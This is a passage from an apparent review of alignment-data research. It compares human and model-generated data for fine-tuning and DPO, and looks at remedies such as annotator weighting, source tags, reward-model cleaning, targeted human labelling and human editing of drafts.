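Llama did worse when trained on mixtures than on either source alone, and this may have been because its summaries left out essential points. They averaged only 37 tokens, compared with 92 after generated data alone and 213 after human data alone. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that mixing dilutes the better source, but dilution would not explain the result. According to the theory of SFT, a model that imitates a mixture should score between the models trained on each source, here between 59% and 72%. A shortage of generated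 data doesn't explain it either, because even the 99/1 split included about 6,700 generated pairs. That is more than the $100 budget provided, and the pairs from that budget had brought most of the improvement on their own.

The differences are also hard to interpret because people disagree about what makes a good summary. Two of the researchers judged 50 pairs of summaries and agreed on only 60% of them, compared with 80% for helpfulness. The judge model agreed with each researcher about as often as they agreed with each other, so it is a reasonable substitute for one more person but a poor guide to what most readers would prefer. Each result averages only two training runs, and although the two gave similar curves, any bias in the judge model would affect both.

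Every mixture in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment contained at least 9,500 human examples, so it does not show whether adding a hundred or so to a large generated set would help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives some evidence that a small share of human work can help reward models. It attributes most of its gains to pairs that people had verified, although human effort covered only a couple of per cent of the final pool. A small amount of human work may help more when people choose where to apply it, for example on comparisons that are hard for models.

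### Replacing human examples one for one

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) tested small amounts of human data on two older kinds of task: fact verification (deciding whether a passage supports a claim) and evidence-based question answering (answering a question from a passage). Ashok and May prompted GPT-3.5-Turbo with a few human examples to generate new ones about other passages. They then fine-tuned Llama3-8B on datasets of a fixed size, replacing more and more of the human examples with generated ones.

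On almost all of the eight datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples with generated ones lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered it a great deal. In sets of 5,000 examples, including 125 human ones gave reliably better results than using none. The pattern held when GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the generated examples. Human data also kept its advantage when the training and test questions came from different datasets, so the advantage didn't come only from learning the quirks of one dataset.

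Most of the apparent conflict with Banerjee and colleagues disappears once we account for what each kind of example costs. Ashok and May fitted the curve $y = a_0 + a_1 \log x$ to the scores $y$ of models trained on $x$ generated examples. If adding 200 human examples raises the score to $y^*$, reaching that score with generated examples alone would take $\exp\big((y^* - a_0)/a_1\big)$ of them in total. Dividing the number of extra generated examples by 200 gives the ratio of human price to generated price at which the two purchases are equally good.

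| Dataset | Task | Extra generated examples that match 200 human ones (median) | Break-even price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairyTaleQA | Answer questions about stories | 36,901 | 185 |
| WANLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 16,905 | 85 |
| ROPES | Apply a passage to a new situation | 6,006 | 30 |
| FEVER | Check claims against Wikipedia | 237 | 1.2 |

If a human example costs 130 times as much as a generated one, the ratio from Banerjee and colleagues, human examples would be the better purchase only on FairyTaleQA. At 70 to 1, they would also be the better purchase on WANLI. Ashok and May warn against taking the extreme values literally, since they come from extending the curve to datasets far larger than any they trained on. Still, a human example can be worth dozens of generated ones and not be worth its price.

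The tasks in Ashok and May's study favour small amounts of human data more than those in Banerjee and colleagues' study. In Ashok and May's study, people wrote the test questions and answers, and models are scored on how well they match those answers. For question answering, the score measures word and phrase overlap with the human answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers were longer than people's, so a few human examples can teach the model being trained the expected length and wording. Banerjee and colleagues' study did not use a human answer as the target, so the judge could prefer something else.

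The training methods differ as well. Ashok and May used only supervised fine-tuning, mostly on short answers or labels. Banerjee and colleagues trained models to imitate whole responses and then applied DPO, which can exaggerate whatever separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones. Neither study varied the method, so it is unclear how much this difference matters. In both studies, though, models trained on mixtures with a substantial share of human data could perform much like models trained on human data alone. That was good in Ashok and May's tests, where human data gave better results than generated data, but bad for Llama's summaries, where generated data gave better results.

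Other fixed-size comparisons favour human examples. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025), performance fell gradually as the generated share rose, and even a 10% share increased the test loss. Test loss measures how well a model predicts real text, so it rises with any shift towards a generated style, even a helpful one. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) tested text classification in several languages. Human and generated examples worked about equally well up to 100 examples. Performance with generated data then levelled off, and at 400 examples human data led by up to 5% in widely used languages and up to 10% in languages with less training text.

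*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that the best pre-training mixture contained about 30% rephrased text and 70% ordinary web text. The best ratio of generated to human data for alignment may differ, because rephrased text keeps the content of a human document, while a model writing a response has to produce the content itself.

### People and models doing the same tasks

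In the experiments so far, people mostly contributed labels, short answers or forum comments. In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks that people carried out themselves. They trained a model to use websites by imitating demonstrations, which are records of each click, scroll and keystroke. Crowd workers produced some of these, and software agents, mostly running on Google's Gemini models, produced the rest. The scores are percentages of tasks completed on two tests with live websites.

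| Source of demonstrations | Number | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28,000 | 27.8 | 13.2 |
| Software | 106,000 | 67.8 | 22.0 |
| Both | 134,000 | 68.5 | 21.4 |

Adding the human demonstrations to the generated ones made almost no difference. The generated set was nearly four times as large, so Gupta and colleagues also collected 2,700 demonstrations from each source with identical instructions. The model trained on generated demonstrations again did better, scoring 53.0 versus 35.4 on WebVoyager and 16.8 versus 9.0 on Online-Mind2Web.

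They think people were harder to imitate because they explored unfamiliar sites and took detours. The agents took more direct routes because they read a structured description of each page that listed its buttons and links. People also scrolled by varying amounts, while the agents always scrolled by one full screen. These demonstrations varied for reasons other than skill. A person who explores before finishing the task has still done it correctly, but a model that copies the exploration may never finish. The tests stopped every attempt after 30 steps. Human demonstrations in the final dataset averaged 21 steps, compared with 11 to 13 for the agents, so the limit probably hurt the model trained on human work more.

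Only the human demonstrations included scrolling within one part of a page, such as a menu. The model trained on them alone sometimes did this, but the model trained on both sources almost always scrolled the whole page. This resembles the majority vote that theory predicts when one source supplies most of the examples.

People may improve training data more by writing prompts than by writing responses. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) took prompts from real users' chats and had recent models write new responses. Llama-3.1-8B did better after training on this data than after training on Magpie, a family of datasets whose prompts are also written by models. It also did better than after training on the original replies to the same users, which date from mid-2023 and include some from GPT and Claude models.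 Because people wrote only the prompts and models wrote all the new responses, Llama didn't have to imitate both human and model answers.

### When the source decides the label

Combining sources within a preference pair carries a further risk, because the source can reveal which response was chosen. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined how this affects safety in six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first gave the models SFT that included safety examples. They then built preference pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts in several ways and trained each model on them with DPO. Finally, they used GPT-4o to judge how often the models fully complied with 100 harmful requests. The last column averages the six models' results.

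| Chosen response | Rejected response | What decided the label | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | The trained model's own | The source | 54% |
| A larger model's | The trained model's own | The source | 55% |
| "Human-chosen" response from an existing dataset | The trained model's own | The source | 57% |
| Best from six similar models | Worst from the same six | A reward model | 28% |
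| Best from 11 models, including GPT-4o | Worst from the same 11 | A reward model | 22% |
| From the existing dataset | From the existing dataset | Human annotation | 26% |
| The trained model's own best | The trained model's own worst | A reward model | 14% |

Each model's average score on five general benchmarks differed by at most two points across the same ways of building pairs, but some individual benchmark scores differed more. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU after it was trained to prefer GPT-4o's responses to its own, compared with 47% after training on the original pairs. A gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, largely offset that loss in the average.

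*More is Less* concludes that models learn safety better from their own outputs than from those of stronger models or humans. The comparison with humans fails because no people wrote the "human-chosen" responses. Three versions of Alpaca, a small language model, generated them for the *PKU-SafeRLHF* dataset (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), and people then labelled them with help from AI. The general tests had no human-written responses either. *More is Less* calls the original UltraFeedback pairs human-labelled, but GPT-4 supplied those labels.

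The table also suggests a different conclusion, that mixing models does much less harm than letting a response's source decide its label. Attacks succeeded more than half the time when the source decided the label, and at most 28% of the time when a reward model or people did. Pairs from 11 models gave a success rate of 22%, compared with 14% for a model's own responses, which were still safer in all six cases.

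Deciding by source can also produce wrong labels. The models already had some safety training, so they presumably refused some of the harmful prompts. The rule would still label such a refusal as rejected, even if the chosen response was less safe. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. It also doesn't give the success rate before DPO, so it's unclear whether the training damaged the models' safety or merely failed to improve it.

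### What the linear classifier proves

Wang, Chen and colleagues favour another explanation, that the models learned to recognise the source. They trained a linear classifier, the simple kind that Geng and colleagues used in their proof, to tell chosen responses from rejected ones:

$$P(\text{chosen} \mid y) = \sigma\big(w^\top h(y) + b\big)$$

Here $h(y)$ is the response as a list of numbers, $w$ contains their weights and $b$ is a constant. If a rule this simple can separate the two groups, a language model should be able to do so easily. Almost all scores were close to 1 or 0 when the chosen responses came from GPT-4o and the rejected ones from the trained model. When both came from the trained model, the scores overlapped. Similarly, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps for the GPT-4o pairs but only gradually for the others.

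These results prove that a shortcut was available, but not that the model relied on it or that the difference was superficial. If every chosen response politely refused a harmful request and every rejected one complied, a linear classifier could probably separate them easily, even though the difference would be exactly what the developer wanted to teach. In the worked example with human style and correctness, the classifier would also succeed without showing which feature it had used.

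Across all the models and datasets, attacks succeeded least often when the two groups were moderately easy to separate. But the datasets where the groups were easiest to separate were also the ones where the source determined the label, so wrong labels could produce the same pattern.

The researchers also tried to find the shortcut by removing likely candidates from the pairs with "human-chosen" responses. Before these changes, attacks succeeded 51% of the time. The rate was 49% after they matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they kept only pairs that were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test requests, these differences could all be due to chance. Length, formatting and relevance therefore don't seem to be the main cause, and the shortcut, if there was one, remains unidentified. A more direct test would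 be to rewrite GPT-4o's responses in the trained model's style without changing their content, then see whether safety improves.

### Mixing responses and judging them on merit

Combining responses from different sources can help when a reward model labels the pairs. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, trained models on UltraFeedback prompts with responses from the model itself, from other models, or from both in equal parts. A reward model chose the better response in every pair, and each version had the same number of pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, the Tülu-3-8B-SFT model won 15.2% of comparisons after training on its own responses, 14.2% after training on other models' responses and 20.6% after training on both. The gain was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose win rates were 27.3%, 27.9% and 29.4%, in the same order.

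For Llama, training on its own responses worked better for mathematics and coding, while training on other models' responses worked better for creative writing and personal recommendations. An equal mixture of the two worked better than other proportions. Li and Khashabi then kept only the best-scoring 40% of the UltraFeedback pairs and mixed them with the same amount of the model's own data, which improved the result further. Making the model's own responses more varied didn't help, because their quality fell.

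He and colleagues found a similar benefit from putting both sources in the same pair. They compared one of the trained model's responses with each of four from other models and used the scores to label the better one. This beat using only other models' responses by 1.4 points and using only the trained model's own by 2.6. Here the source didn't determine the label, so recognising a style was less useful to the model.

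Neither study measured resistance to harmful requests, which *More is Less* found was still somewhat weakened by combining models. Both also mixed one kind of generated text with another. In Banerjee and colleagues' mixtures, each pair came entirely from the human-labelled data or entirely from the generated data, so the model was never trained on a comparison between the two. None of these experiments paired an answer written by a professional with one written by a model and had a careful judge choose between them on merit.

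## Tests of remedies: weighting, labelling, cleaning and editing

The remedies available to a developer with data of uneven quality depend on what it knows about each example. Some require only a record of who labelled each example, while others require new human work on part or all of the dataset.

| What the developer needs | What it does | Fault it corrects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name or number of each annotator | Gives less weight to unreliable annotators | Wrong labels that come from unequal skill | Keeping records of annotators |
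| The source of each response | Tags responses by source and asks the model for the best one | Differences between sources | Almost nothing |
| A score for each response | Removes or relabels suspect pairs | Wrong labels and some poor prompts | Running several models over the data |
| Human time for labelling | Sends selected pairs to people | Wrong labels | Human labels for part of the data |
| Human time for editing | Has people revise drafts | Poor responses | Skilled work on every draft |

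### Weighting annotators by learned reliability

Fine-tuning normally gives every label the same weight. REALM, the method that Ghiasvand and colleagues developed, treats each label as a mixture of an informed answer and a random guess, and it learns during training how much each annotator guesses. The probability that annotator $i$ gives label $\tilde y$ to item $x$ is

$$P(\tilde y \mid x, i) = \beta_i\,P_\theta(\tilde y \mid x) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

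Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, $P_\theta(\tilde y \mid x)$ is the model's probability for the label, and $\beta_i$ is the annotator's expertise, from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the model and the expertise values together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Nobody has to supply correct answers or say which annotators are good.

Suppose annotators classify the combination of warfarin and ibuprofen as safe, risky or unknown. The model currently gives "risky" a probability of 90% and "safe" 5%, and an annotator chooses "safe". If the annotator's expertise is 0.9, the formula gives this label a probability of $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1/3 = 0.078$. The first term supplies 57% of that total, so the label pulls the model towards "safe" 57% as strongly as in ordinary fine-tuning. If the annotator's expertise is 0.1, the probability is $0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.9/3 = 0.305$. The first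 term supplies only 1.6% of that, so the label hardly affects the model.

The label also changes the estimate of the annotator's expertise. The model gave "safe" a probability of 5%, below the 33% of a random guess, so choosing it lowers that estimate. This is circular, because the model learns from the annotators while its predictions determine how much each annotator counts. It can go wrong if the model has learned little about the subject and most annotators share a mistake.

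One simulation by Ghiasvand and colleagues shows how much the model's existing knowledge can matter. They used PIQA, a test of everyday physics with two answer options, and simulated one annotator who was right 90% of the time and two who were each right 10% of the time, so about 63% of the labels were wrong. Their largest model reached 26% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning and 76% with REALM, close to the 78% it reached with perfect labels.

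The formula alone cannot explain this success, because treating the two bad annotators as experts and the good one as a guesser would fit the labels better. The model probably knew enough physics at the start to favour the right annotator. A smaller model was 66% accurate when the expertise estimates changed quickly, before it had absorbed the wrong labels, but only 42% accurate when they changed slowly. The method might not favour a lone pharmacist over people who share a misconception if the model had never learned about the interaction.

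Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested REALM on real labels from the three crowdsourced datasets in which workers' accuracy varied widely. It gave the best results in all 12 comparisons, beating the strongest alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. The alternatives included majority voting and the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each annotator's typical errors before training begins. REALM's average lead was 4.2 points when each item had only one label, so voting was impossible, and 1.6 points when items had several.

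REALM would probably help less with an ordinary crowd. Ghiasvand and colleagues kept only the most and least accurate workers, such as the top 150 and bottom 150 for each Wikipedia dataset, which exaggerates the differences in skill. REALM made little difference on the control dataset, GoEmotions, where all the raters were about equally good. Its results there ranged from 0.2 points worse than the best alternative to 0.4 points better.

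REALM also wastes some information by ignoring the labels of a worker who nearly always gives the opposite of the correct answer. It can't reverse those labels because its expertise values can't fall below zero. The basic version also gives each person a single expertise value for all subjects. A version with a separate value for each subject beat ordinary fine-tuning in every simulated test.

REALM's most important limit is that it works only with fixed answer options. Its formula divides by $K$, the number of options, which is undefined when people answer the warfarin question in their own words, so REALM can't give less weight to a poor writer's demonstrations. Preference labels have fixed options, so a reward model could use a similar formula, but Ghiasvand and colleagues didn't test one. Expertise is also hardest to estimate with two options, because a guesser is right half the time.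 On PIQA, REALM estimated the good annotator's expertise at only 0.28, although it still ranked the annotators correctly.

### Telling the model where each response came from

For free text, a developer can use the source of each response instead. In *OpenChat*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-13B on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. GPT-4 wrote the responses in about 6,000 of them, and the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. The researchers tagged each conversation with the model that wrote its responses. After training, they always gave their own model the GPT-4 tag to get the better kind of response.

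Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,c)\sim D}\big[w_c \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\big]$$

where $c$ is the source and $w_c$ is its weight, 1 for GPT-4 and 0.1 for GPT-3.5. Without the tag and the weight, this would be ordinary SFT. At a weight of 0.1, the 64,000 weaker conversations count for about as much in total as the 6,000 stronger ones.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues derive the weights from a reinforcement learning objective that gives all GPT-4 responses one reward and all GPT-3.5 responses a lower one. Since all responses with the same tag have the same reward, the weights don't change the ideal result. Given the GPT-4 tag, an ideal model would reproduce GPT-4's responses, good and bad, in their original proportions. The weights matter because a real model has limited capacity and training time, and the weights direct more of both to the better source.

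The experiments support this division of labour between tag and weight. The scores are average win rates on three chat benchmarks:

| Training data and method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| All conversations, with tags and weights | 77.3 |
| All conversations, with tags only | 74.0 |
| GPT-4 conversations only, ordinary SFT | 64.5 |
| All conversations, with weights only | 60.5 |
| All conversations, ordinary SFT | 52.7 |
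| GPT-3.5 conversations only, ordinary SFT | 42.8 |

The model trained on the mixture with ordinary SFT scored between the models trained on each source alone, as theory predicts. Adding tags raised the score by 21 points, and adding weights raised it by another 3. The tagged model beat the one trained on GPT-4's responses alone, so the weaker conversations were useful once tagged.

That last advantage came mostly from one benchmark, MT-bench, where the win rate rose from 33.4 to 57.5. It rose only from 84.4 to 85.0 on Vicuna-bench and from 85.8 to 89.5 on AlpacaEval. These figures also imply an average of 67.9 for training on GPT-4 conversations alone, not the 64.5 that the paper reports. GPT-4 judged MT-bench and may favour its own style, but that should also have helped the model trained only on GPT-4's responses.

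Tags take almost no work to add if the developer knows where its responses came from. They become less reliable if writers secretly use AI, because some generated responses would then be tagged "human". A tag for a whole group also doesn't reflect differences in skill within it, so a model asked for a pharmacist's answer would imitate careful and careless pharmacists alike. Separate tags for each writer could help, but many writers produce too few responses for a model to learn what distinguishes them.

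The developer also has to know which source is better. That was easy with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but no source was best for every task in the experiments that mixed human and generated data. With a tagged model, the developer could at least compare the sources after training and choose a tag for each kind of task.

### Scoring pairs and removing suspect ones

Tags and weights apply equally to all the work of a source or annotator. A developer can also score individual responses and look for pairs in which the rejected response seems better than the chosen one. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 automatic methods for cleaning preference data. They applied each method to four datasets, trained Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset with SFT and then DPO, and compared the resulting model with one trained on the original data.

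Some methods used GPT-4o to score both responses. Others used reward models, either trained on the dataset in question or taken from a public leaderboard. The leaderboard version took a vote of six reward models on whether each label was wrong, and the threshold for treating a pair as suspect was either a majority or all six votes. Most of these methods came in two forms, one that removed suspect pairs and one that swapped their labels. The remaining methods used simpler signs of quality, such as how complex or varied the prompts were.

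A separate reward model scored the trained models' responses, with higher scores being better:

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority vote, remove pairs | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, swap labels | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, remove pairs | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
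| GPT-4o, remove pairs | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Keep only complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing pairs by majority vote was the only method that raised this score on all four datasets. Across all 13 methods and four datasets, cleaning made the model worse more often than it helped, with improvements in 22 of 52 cases. UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4, benefited least. When one method removed the pairs with the smallest reward gaps from UltraFeedback, the score fell steadily as the share removed rose from 10% to 40%.

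Swapping labels usually did worse than removing pairs. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had marked as suspect. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Swapping the label doesn't help when a poor prompt led to two useless responses, and some of the suspect labels were already right.

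Removing the pairs that all six reward models marked as wrong lowered the PKU-SafeRLHF score from 6.32 to 3.27. Removing the pairs that a majority marked as wrong raised it to 8.48, even though this removed all of the same pairs and more. If label errors alone explained the results, removing the most obvious ones should not have lowered the score. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from variation between training runs.

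Yeh and Li also tested the majority vote with eight training algorithms, including DPO, and it raised the score in 30 of 32 cases. With DPO and five different base models, it raised the score in 15 of 20. All five failures were on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's developers had already discarded the annotators who disagreed most with the others, so that dataset may have had fewer errors left to remove.

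However, the voting models and the model that scored the results may share some biases. Yeh and Li took the voting models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the top 20 models there use the same base model or very similar training data, and it counts the scoring model among these related models. In a second evaluation, judged by GPT-4o, models trained after the majority vote won or tied 65% to 77% of comparisons with the original models. But ties count as successes, so two equally good models would also score above 50%.

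Cleaning by vote needs no new human labels, but it corrects only part of the problem, because a correctly labelled pair of mediocre responses passes the vote. Cleaning can also fail, as it did with SHP's Reddit comments, though that attempt used vote counts and topics instead of reward models.

### Choosing which comparisons people should label

Human labels cost more than labels from a language model, so it helps to know where they are worth the money. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a method from the Allen Institute for AI that predicts which comparisons benefit from a human label. The researchers collected both human and GPT-4 labels for more than 10,000 comparisons, in a dataset called MultiPref. This let them train reward models on different mixtures of the two and score each model on RewardBench.

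From these results, the researchers fitted an equation that predicts a mixture's score from how many of the comparisons sent to people have particular features, such as a long prompt or two very similar responses. Using the equation takes far less computing than training a reward model, so they could try many mixtures and choose the one with the highest predicted score.

On MultiPref, a mixture of human and model labels, about 37% of them human, beat a dataset labelled entirely by people. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity. Miranda suggests that simple comparisons don't need a person, while very complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for models.

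The mixture may beat all-human labels because GPT-4's labels suit RewardBench better, rather than because the right comparisons were chosen. In that case, almost any mixture with enough GPT-4 labels would win. RewardBench is also a doubtful measure. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared 31 open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably improve results on newer tests. The method saves money only when developers reuse the equation on other datasets, because fitting it requires both human and GPT-4 labels for the original one. Miranda reports similar benefits on several existing datasets, including HelpSteer2.

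### Using human labels to guide models

The Skywork project used a small set of human labels to guide a much larger number of AI labels. Its annotators first checked a set of preference pairs carefully. The team then trained a reward model on AI-labelled data and tested it on the human-checked pairs. For each pair the model got wrong, the team searched a large pool of unchecked data for up to eight similar pairs. It retrieved fewer for pairs the model got right with low confidence. Language models labelled the new pairs, using prompts that included similar human-labelled examples. The team repeated this cycle eight times.

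To test this approach, the project relabelled its human-checked pairs in four ways and measured how often the new labels matched the original human ones:

| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar examples retrieved | 93% | 84% |

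The first column covers pairs with an uncontroversial label, mostly questions of fact, mathematics or code. The second covers pairs on which reasonable people might disagree.

These percentages measure agreement with the team's original labels, so 93% does not mean that the guided models were right 93% of the time. The original annotators could use search engines and leading language models, which puts people without AI tools at a disadvantage. The retrieved examples also came from the same human-checked data, so the language models may have learned those annotators' habits as well as better judgement. The table shows only that guided models can reproduce this team's decisions more closely than unaided people can.

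A better test is whether the labels produce better reward models. The team started with one that averaged 71.0 across its benchmarks and added pairs that people had checked under three conditions:

- Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average to 71.4.
- With a description of the task and guidelines for judging that particular pair, they raised it to 72.1.
- With search engines and language models as well, they raised it to 74.2.

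The same people worked under all three conditions, on different but similar sets of pairs. Differences between the sets could account for up to 0.6 points, so the first gain may not be real. Most of the benefit came from guidance and tools, which suggests that a developer can make up for some differences in skill by giving annotators a way to check what they don't know. For example, a general annotator with a search engine can look up warfarin and ibuprofen.

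AI filtering helped much less without human guidance. After eight rounds, reward models trained on data that only AI had filtered scored 74.2, compared with 79.0 with human guidance and 72.2 for unfiltered data.

The project also tried reversing the labels of pairs it had discarded, which raised the score from 79.0 to 83.0. Yeh and Li found that reversing labels usually did harm, but the results are compatible because reversal helps only if the filter is accurate. People agreed with 92% of the reversals chosen by the project's own reward models, one of which was trained only on human-verified labels, but with about 60% of those chosen by two older public reward models. At that rate, reversing ten labels corrects about six and introduces about four errors, so removing the pairs is safer. Without human guidance, reversing labels made almost no difference in Skywork's tests (74.5 compared with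 74.2).

The improvement also appeared in assistants trained with the reward model. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning with its 8-billion-parameter reward model, and the resulting assistant averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks. The average was 33.2 before reinforcement learning and 34.4 after training with a larger reward model from the project's previous generation.

Fewer than 20 human annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. At the project's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, these would have cost between $10,000 and $70,000, not counting the language models.

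### Having people edit drafts

Editing is the only one of these remedies that improves the responses themselves. Baichuan has annotators edit weak drafts, but it never published a comparison with unedited ones. *Fine-tuning with HED-IT* (Occhipinti, Marchi and colleagues, 2024) compares edited and unedited Italian dialogues. The drafts were film script excerpts, excerpts that ChatGPT had rewritten, and dialogues that ChatGPT wrote from scratch. Two master's students in computational linguistics edited the drafts, cutting repetition, stock endings and the constant politeness of ChatGPT's characters.

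Occhipinti and colleagues then fine-tuned a language model in three sizes on the edited and the unedited dialogues. The models trained on edited text did better with human judges and on automatic measures. The advantage was large for small models and shrank with model size, perhaps because larger models already write fluent dialogue and have less to learn from such edits. Correcting factual mistakes might still help larger models, but the experiment tested style and coherence more than knowledge.

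Part of the benefit may come from removing the worst dialogues rather than from improving the wording of the others. The students deleted dialogues that were not worth repairing, which made up 23% of all drafts and 56% of the film excerpts.

Editing was also faster than writing. One annotator edited 39 dialogues an hour but wrote only 17 from scratch. The time saved could be smaller in a technical field such as pharmacy, where the annotator has to check every claim in a draft before deciding what to change.

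Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected human edits on a much larger scale for HelpSteer3, more than 14,000 in all. They used the edits to train a model that revises another model's draft while the user waits. A second model, trained on the annotators' written feedback, writes the feedback that the editing model uses to revise the draft. With both models, Llama-3.3-70B's score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts, rose from 62.4 to 74.8. Both models started as copies of Llama-3.3-70B, so the improvement did not come from a stronger model, though some of it may have come from the extra computation on each answer.

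For a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, the score rose only from 85.0 to 87.0, which is close to the margin of error. When that model criticised and revised its own drafts without the human-trained helpers, it scored 84.6. Training on human feedback and edits therefore seems to teach something that the model doesn't do when simply asked to revise its own work. People also compared Nemotron's answers with those from an enlarged version of the editing system, which wrote several drafts and picked the best result. They preferred the edited answers on 16 prompts and the originals on 7, and saw no difference on 21. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time.

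The project also shows that editors differ in skill or effort, just as writers do. Early on, many edits ignored the feedback, and the team had the work redone. These bad edits were on average 122 characters shorter than the draft, while good edits were 33 characters longer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that deleting text is easier than writing it.

SFT on human edits can also teach a model to copy its input. After this training, the editing model returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the feedback described clear faults. People usually keep most of a draft, so a model can predict most of the tokens in an edited response by copying. Wang, Zeng and colleagues solved this by training a reward model to prefer good edits to bad edits and unchanged drafts, then using it for reinforcement learning. An assistant trained on edited responses alone would not have this copying problem,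 because it never sees the draft.

They came closest to testing edited responses as training data when they ran the enlarged system on about 22,000 prompts and fine-tuned models on its output. Llama-3.3-70B rose from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard. But Nemotron wrote the drafts and already scored 85.0 without any editing, so much of that rise could come from imitating a stronger model. Nemotron's own improvement, from 85.0 to 88.4, is a better guide to what editing and selection added. No person edited these responses directly, so the value of human edits as demonstrations is less certain than their value for training an editor.

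Some developers now use models for the editing too. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes a translation system whose developers consider human edits scarce and hard to scale. A stronger language model revises each draft translation, an automatic judge scores both versions, and the developers keep the pair only if the revision scores higher. The same check could catch careless human edits before training, as long as the judge gives better answers higher scores. For the warfarin question, it would have to give the added warning about bleeding more weight than the extra length.
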